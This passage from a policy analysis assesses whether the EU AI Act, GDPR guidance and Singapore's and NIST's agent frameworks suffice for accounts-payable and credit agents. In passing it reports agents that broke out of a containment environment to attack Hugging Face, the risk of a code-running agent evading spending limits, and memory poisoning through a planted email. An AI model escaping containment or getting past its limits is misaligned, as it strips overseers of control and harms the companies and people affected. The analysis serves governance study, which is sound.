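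But the names of an agent's tools may not show everything it can reach. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) gives the example of ChatGPT, which can reach a user's Google Drive through a dedicated tool, through a browser with the user's login or by running code with the right credentials. A company that adds a browser may therefore give the agent access to its files without meaning to. The safest arrangement is for the harness to refuse any tool or credential that isn't in the profile, so that nobody can add one without updating the profile. This doesn't help with memory, which changes the agent's behaviour without changing the list of tools.

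Another objection is that developers rate their own systems and have reasons to rate them as safe. Outsiders often can't check these ratings. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) looked for public information on widely used agents and found none for 135 of 240 safety-related entries. It found safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four agents. In Singapore's scheme, developers also declare their systems' capabilities, but a central team audits the declarations. The company that deploys an agent can check much of the profile because it controls the accounts, spending limits and credentials. It can't easily check how the model behaves over a long task, so it depends on the developer or an independent tester for that.

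Capability is also hard to measure before deployment. Even ExxonMobil's reviewers rated their engineering assistant C3 "with emerging characteristics of C4". This uncertainty matters less for the version that pays within a limit, because the company can assume that the agent will do the worst thing its permissions allow and ask whether it could afford to lose just under 5,000 a day.

That reasoning works only if the agent can't get around its limits. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had broken out of an environment meant to contain them, so a list of their permissions would have badly understated what they could do. A payment agent with a few fixed tools has few ways to break out. The version that runs the whole function can write and run code, so someone has to test whether it can get past a spending limit before the company relies on that limit.

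## Whether current frameworks suffice for each profile

Nobody outside the company can insist on such a test unless some rule applies to the system. A framework, meaning a law, a standard or a body of official guidance, suffices for a capability profile if it meets three conditions:

1. It applies to the system.
2. Its duties address the assumptions that fail for that profile.
3. A company can comply with it, and someone else can check that it has.

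If the first or second condition fails, the rules themselves have a gap, and lawmakers or courts have to close it. If only the third fails, the rules require the right thing, but nobody yet has the tests, records or staff to carry it out, and passing another law doesn't fix that.

### Two systems with the same design

The EU AI Act reserves its main duties for "high-risk" systems. A system's purpose decides whether it counts as one, so an agent doesn't qualify merely because it can do a lot on its own. Some high-risk systems are products, or safety components of products, that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices. The rest have a purpose listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, education or judging a person's creditworthiness.

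Paying invoices isn't on the list of high-risk uses. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reads invoices, checks them against purchase orders, routes them for approval and triggers payment. The paper concludes that the GDPR applies to this agent, but that the agent is high-risk only if it also assesses creditworthiness. All four versions of the accounts-payable system therefore fall outside the high-risk rules, including the one that runs the whole function.

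Suppose the company also sells to individuals, such as self-employed decorators, and builds a second agent to decide how much credit each of them gets. This agent has the same design as the version that runs the whole function, with an orchestrator, subagents, scripts and notes from earlier months. It is high-risk because it assesses the creditworthiness of people, though a system that rated only limited companies would not be high-risk.

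Treating the two systems differently is reasonable because the Act protects health, safety and fundamental rights, and refusing someone credit can affect their life more than paying an invoice late. But approving actions one by one fails in both systems for the same reasons, and only the credit system has to meet the Act's rules on oversight.

### Oversight and records under the Act

The Act divides duties between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it. A company that builds a credit agent for its own use is both.

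Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, stay alert to automation bias, override a result and stop the system. Oversight measures must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which it is used.

Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve every action. Nannini and colleagues interpret it to mean that the provider's risk assessment determines whether people step in before, during or after an action, with a stricter rule for biometric identification. They think reviewing an action afterwards isn't enough if it is irreversible and leaves an unacceptable risk. In that case, they suggest that the harness hold only the steps that depend on the pending action, so the agent can continue with the rest.

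Article 12 requires a high-risk system to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. For an agent, Nannini and colleagues think the log must be detailed enough to reconstruct which tools it called, what data it retrieved, what reasoning led to the action and what happened next. The log also must not store more personal data than necessary. Even such a log may not show why the agent refused someone credit.

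Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also keep the logs it controls for at least six months, which can be too short for an agent with persistent memory. If the credit agent saves a false note in January that a decorator missed two payments, and refuses her credit in September because of it, the company may already have deleted the January log.

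Together, these duties address legibility, attention and correction fairly directly. They are much weaker on locality and on tracing an instruction to someone entitled to give it. (The "authority" in Article 26 is the overseer's power to intervene.) The Act's separate duty to manage risks could cover both gaps, but only if the provider recognises them as risks.

None of these duties applies yet. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, moved the start date to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. These dates won't move if the technical standards are late again. The proposed changes to the GDPR are separate from this law and still under negotiation.

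Some parts of the Act already apply, including bans on manipulative techniques and, since 2 August 2026, transparency rules. People must be told when they are dealing with an AI system. A supplier's bookkeeper should therefore know that an AI agent wrote the email asking about a late fee, but this rule doesn't entitle the bookkeeper to know who told the agent to write it.

### The Commission's position on agents

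The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* states that the Act's definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose model are enough to cover agents, so agents are not a separate legal category and the rules for systems and models apply to them. A model's autonomy and tool use can also help determine whether it poses a systemic risk, in which case its developer has extra duties. The Commission calls its regulatory thinking about agents "only preliminary".

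This answer establishes that the Act can apply to agents, but gives providers little help in complying. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) are more specific about which systems are high-risk.

The law firm Arthur Cox says that under the draft, a person's involvement doesn't affect whether a system is high-risk, because it doesn't change what the system is for. Having an employee approve each decision might take the credit agent outside Article 22 of the GDPR, but not outside the high-risk rules.

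The draft also treats several AI systems as one if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person. It does the same for agents that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose. Without such a rule, the company could have one subagent collect payment records, another summarise them and a third suggest a limit. It could then claim that the first two do only preparatory work, which the Act can exempt. Slaughter and May, another law firm, says the rule is meant to stop companies from avoiding the Act through system design.

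Assessing the parts together is sensible, but the rule only determines whether the duties apply. It gives the person overseeing the credit agent no way to follow what one subagent passes to another.

Under the draft, a general agent may count as high-risk if its supplier markets it as useful for almost anything without consistently excluding high-risk uses. Excluding them in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising promotes them. A company that buys an agent can also become its provider under the draft by changing the agent's purpose. If the company let its bought-in invoice agent start judging decorators' creditworthiness, it would take on the provider's duties as well as its own.

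The consultation on the draft guidelines closed in July 2026, and Legal 500 reported on 20 November that the Commission had not yet adopted the final version. Secure Privacy, a compliance company, says the Commission plans to adopt it by the end of the year. Even once adopted, the guidelines won't be binding, since only the EU Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### Drift that nobody can trace

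Nannini and colleagues reach a much harsher conclusion about some agents. Their argument runs as follows.

1. Before a high-risk system goes on the market, its provider must assess it and show that it meets the Act's requirements.
2. If the system later changes in a way the assessment did not foresee, and the change affects its compliance or its purpose, the Act calls this a "substantial modification", and the system needs a new assessment.
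3. An agent can change without anyone modifying it, for example by building up memory or finding new ways to combine its tools.
4. If the provider can't detect such a change, it can't know whether the original assessment still holds.
5. The provider therefore can't show that the agent meets the requirements on oversight, accuracy, records and monitoring, so it may not put the agent on the market.

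An agent is allowed to adapt by choosing among documented tools or looking things up if the provider foresaw and tested this. A model that continues training on its users' data may need a new assessment. The hardest case is gradual change that nobody planned. EU guidance on product law has a test for when a software change makes a new product, but the test was written for separate updates, and an agent may change a little every day. Nannini and colleagues consider this mismatch the deepest tension in the current rules.

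Whether current frameworks suffice depends on whether drift in the agent's behaviour is "untraceable", and a provider can often make it traceable. Nannini and colleagues recommend saving regular versions of the agent's tools, memory and rules, comparing its behaviour with the original assessment, and reassessing it when the difference passes a set threshold. For example, a company could keep 500 past credit applications and run them through the agent every month with its current memory. If about five decisions usually change by chance, a month in which forty change calls for an investigation.

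On this reading, the Act bans high-risk agents whose behaviour nobody can track, not agents with memory in general. A law on high-risk systems ought to keep untrackable agents away from credit decisions.

The answer works less well for a system made of several agents. The monthly test shows that decisions have changed, but not which subagent caused the change, and it covers only applications like the 500 in the set. Nannini and colleagues report that no one has yet published a validated method for evaluating drift in such systems. A provider could therefore understand exactly what the Act requires and still be unable to prove that it complies.

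The delay also changes the practical effect of the paper's conclusion, because until December 2027 the high-risk duties can't keep the credit agent off the market. The paper dates from April 2026, before lawmakers adopted the delay, and described a ban that was already the legal position.

The company's credit agent may escape the high-risk rules for longer. According to Legal 500, a system already in use before those rules take effect comes under them only if its design changes significantly afterwards. (Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.) If the company starts using its agent in November 2027 and never redesigns it, two years of notes may have changed whom the agent refuses by 2029. It is unclear whether that counts as a change in design. If it doesn't, the agent's decisions can keep changing without the rules ever applying, while a company that rebuilds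 its agent to make it safer may have to meet all of them.

### What the technical standards leave out

The Act states its requirements in general terms, and European standards bodies are writing detailed standards for meeting them. Once the EU has formally recognised a standard, the law presumes that a provider who follows it meets the requirements it covers.

Nannini and colleagues find that the planned standards leave out three risks specific to agents: delegation to other agents, memory that builds up across sessions, and connection to tools outside an agent's original list. These correspond closely to three of the five features that make action-level oversight fail. A provider can still meet the requirements by its own methods, but it has to prove this without a recognised standard. Most of the drafts are confidential, so Nannini and colleagues infer much of their content from the standards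 bodies' public statements, and the final versions could cover more.

International guidance on human oversight, also still a draft, has a related weakness. According to Nannini and colleagues, it assumes a system with clear limits that presents separate outputs to a human reviewer. That assumption fits the loan officer who reviews a single risk score much better than a person overseeing an orchestrator and its subagents.

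### Rules made for a finished product

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) raises the broader objection that the Act tacitly assumes that a system has clear boundaries when it is deployed, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that the law can divide responsibility among people with distinct roles. These assumptions may hold for a conventional system, but all of them are harder to defend for an agent that acts and adapts by itself.

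In one experiment, Anthropic had Claude run a small vending machine in its office. The agent sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked. Anthropic improved the system and added a second agent as its "CEO", but at the Wall Street Journal's offices the new system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. The failure came from how the agent behaved over weeks, not from any single wrong output.

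Gardhouse and colleagues also find that the Act's oversight duties are a poor fit for agents, because companies build agents to work largely without human involvement. They add that regulators lack the money and expertise to supervise agents, and that the split between national authorities and the EU's AI Office could delay action.

A defender of the Act can reply that it is less static than this suggests, because it requires providers to manage risks throughout a system's life, monitor the system after it goes on the market and match oversight to the system's autonomy. The amending law also strengthens enforcement. Legal 500 reports that the AI Office now has exclusive power over many systems whose developer also made the underlying model, and can carry out inspections. When another company takes over as the provider of a high-risk system, the original provider must supply specified information,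 technical access and help. The amended Act requires written agreements with suppliers of models, tools and components.

This reply is strongest on divided responsibility, because contracts and access rights make it easier to find out which company did what. It is weaker on supervision. If the company builds its credit agent on another firm's model, the AI Office's exclusive power over single-developer systems doesn't apply, so a national authority with few specialists could end up handling the case. The reply is weakest on oversight, because a right to information doesn't help a person follow hundreds of steps.

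Better enforcement wouldn't extend the Act's oversight duties to the vending machine, because running a small shop isn't a listed high-risk use.

### Other law that covers the accounts-payable system

The GDPR applies whenever an agent handles information about people, such as the bank details of a self-employed supplier. Nannini and colleagues describe guidance on agents that Spain's data protection authority published in February 2026. The guidance says a company remains legally responsible for what its agent does with personal data, however autonomous the agent is. It also calls for an agent's memory to be separated by purpose and user, with strict time limits and a way to erase entries.

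The Spanish authority also recommends human oversight for any agent that combines untrusted input, access to sensitive data and independent action that affects people. This combination is close to the "lethal trifecta". The warning would be useful to the company because the version that runs the whole function reads strangers' emails, sees suppliers' bank details and makes payments.

But the rule is coarse. The version that pays within a limit arguably combines the same three things, even though its caps and fixed list of accounts make it far safer. And because the rule's remedy is human oversight, a company could comply on paper by adding approval prompts that nobody reads.

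The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for software with a network connection, though it may not cover an agent supplied purely as a web service. These requirements protect systems from attack and tampering, but they don't require an agent in normal operation to avoid harming people. Nannini and colleagues conclude that no EU law imposes such a requirement on agents before they go on the market, unless they are high-risk or part of a physical product.

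### Frameworks written for agents

Singapore published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI on 22 January 2026. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026) found no other formal framework devoted to agentic AI at the time. Singapore's framework describes agentic AI systems as those that use agents to plan across several steps towards a goal, and acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of an agent. Its description fits the accounts-payable versions that plan a month of payments or run the whole function, but probably not the assistant that only fills in forms.

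Under the framework, organisations should limit an agent's powers and access before deployment, and decide which checkpoints require a person's approval. This works very well for the version that pays within a limit. But the framework is voluntary, so a company can ignore it without breaking any rule.

The 2026 Singapore Consensus had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) call it a scientific consensus and "not a policy document", so it is not binding. A companion report on agents sets out ten principles for managing their risks, and human oversight is only one of them. The others include least privilege (giving an agent only the access it needs), traceable identity, auditability, interruptibility and multi-agent stability.

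Bengio and colleagues, whose group includes several companies that build agents, also report that companies can already use tools for some of the principles, while methods for multi-agent systems and their supply chains are still being researched. This agrees with what Nannini and colleagues found in European standards.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) has a framework for banks and other financial firms on safeguards for agents while they are running. The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed* describes it as guidance on how firms can authorise an agent's actions, record them and escalate them to a person. Authorising and escalating actions when the agent takes them is close to what an ordinary company needs for payments, but the framework isn't addressed to the accounts-payable company, which isn't a financial firm.

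Firms may resist wide approval rules because of their cost. The same article cites McKinsey's finding that human oversight made up 70% to 75% of the variable running costs of one bank's customer-service agent. The article argues that a bank should be able to say what risk each checkpoint controls, and should look for evidence that reviewers catch real problems there. Its author works for a software company that has an interest in wider use of agents, but the test is a good one because it would expose a checkpoint where people approve almost everything, including planted errors.

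In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. According to Nannini and colleagues, NIST asked for information in January 2026 on topics such as hostile text, corrupted data and the identity of agents, and launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February. This work may produce standards that help companies control and identify their agents, but a request for information creates no obligations.

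### A verdict for each profile

The table applies the three conditions to a company in the EU. It lists only duties specific to AI, so it leaves out the GDPR and ordinary contract and accounting law.

| System | Binding duties | Gap in the text | Gap in the means | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers questions | Disclosure that it is AI, unless obvious | None that matters | None | Sufficient |
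| Drafts payments | None on oversight | None that matters | None | Sufficient |
| Pays within a limit | None on oversight | No AI rule requires the limit | None | Sufficient only while the company keeps its limits |
| Runs the whole function | Disclosure to people it deals with | Oversight and record duties don't apply | No accepted method for checking handovers or long-term memory | Insufficient |
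| Decides individuals' credit | Oversight, records and risk management from December 2027 | Systems already in use may escape, and logs may expire too soon | The same as for the whole function | Insufficient for now |

The first two versions need little from AI law because people can check their output before it takes effect. No rule requires the company to test whether its clerk catches false invoices, but it has its own reason to, since it bears most of the loss when the clerk misses one.

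The version that pays within a limit is safe because of the company's voluntary choices. If a new finance director raised the daily cap from 5,000 to 500,000, the agent would be far more dangerous, but the duties under the AI Act would not change. A binding rule might help, though a single legal cap would fit few companies. Requiring each company to set a maximum loss and show that the harness enforces it would be easier to justify, and an auditor could test the limit directly.

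Extending Articles 12 and 14 to the version that runs the whole function would not be enough. The company would then have to provide effective oversight of agents that pass instructions to each other, and it would lack the same methods as the credit agent's provider. It could comply sooner by removing some features, for example by blocking scripts from accessing the live ledger and agents from changing accounts. The law could require these restrictions without waiting for research, because existing permission controls can already enforce them.

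By contrast, the Act covers the credit agent's purpose, but much of what the agent needs to comply is missing. This is partly because of its design. A simpler credit system with a fixed model, no memory and no subagents would also be high-risk, but its provider could test it on past applications and expect the results to hold. The company can therefore make compliance much easier by choosing a system with fewer features.

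### The view that existing law is enough if enforced

Someone could reject the last two verdicts and argue that governments should enforce existing laws before writing new ones. The Commission seems to favor this approach in its answer on agents, although it leaves room for further measures.

The case for relying on existing law is strong for the accounts-payable system. If an agent pays a fraudster, the company usually still owes the supplier, and if it empties the account, the company still owes its staff their wages. If the agent leaks a supplier's details, the company is responsible under the GDPR. Because the company can't shift these liabilities onto its agent, it has good reason to limit what the agent can do. A law written for agents would also have to define them, and even Singapore's framework acknowledges that there is no agreed definition.

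One finding that would count against this view is serious harm to outsiders from agents whose operators had complied with every applicable duty. Compensation may not repair such harm, particularly if a small supplier has gone bankrupt while waiting for its money.

The view would also be weakened if, after December 2027, capable and well-funded providers still could not show that their agents meet Article 14. Regulators would then have to keep those agents off the market or accept documents that prove little. Stricter enforcement would expose the problem but would not give providers the methods they need to show compliance.

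A third would be a series of cases in which investigators could not identify who was responsible, as happened at first in the Hugging Face attack. The threat of liability deters a company only if it expects to be identified.

Regulators could gather some of this evidence before 2027 by asking a willing provider to run a credit agent on invented customers, plant a false note through an outside email, and then simulate several months of work. An inspector would then receive only the records the Act requires and try to work out why the agent refused the decorator.
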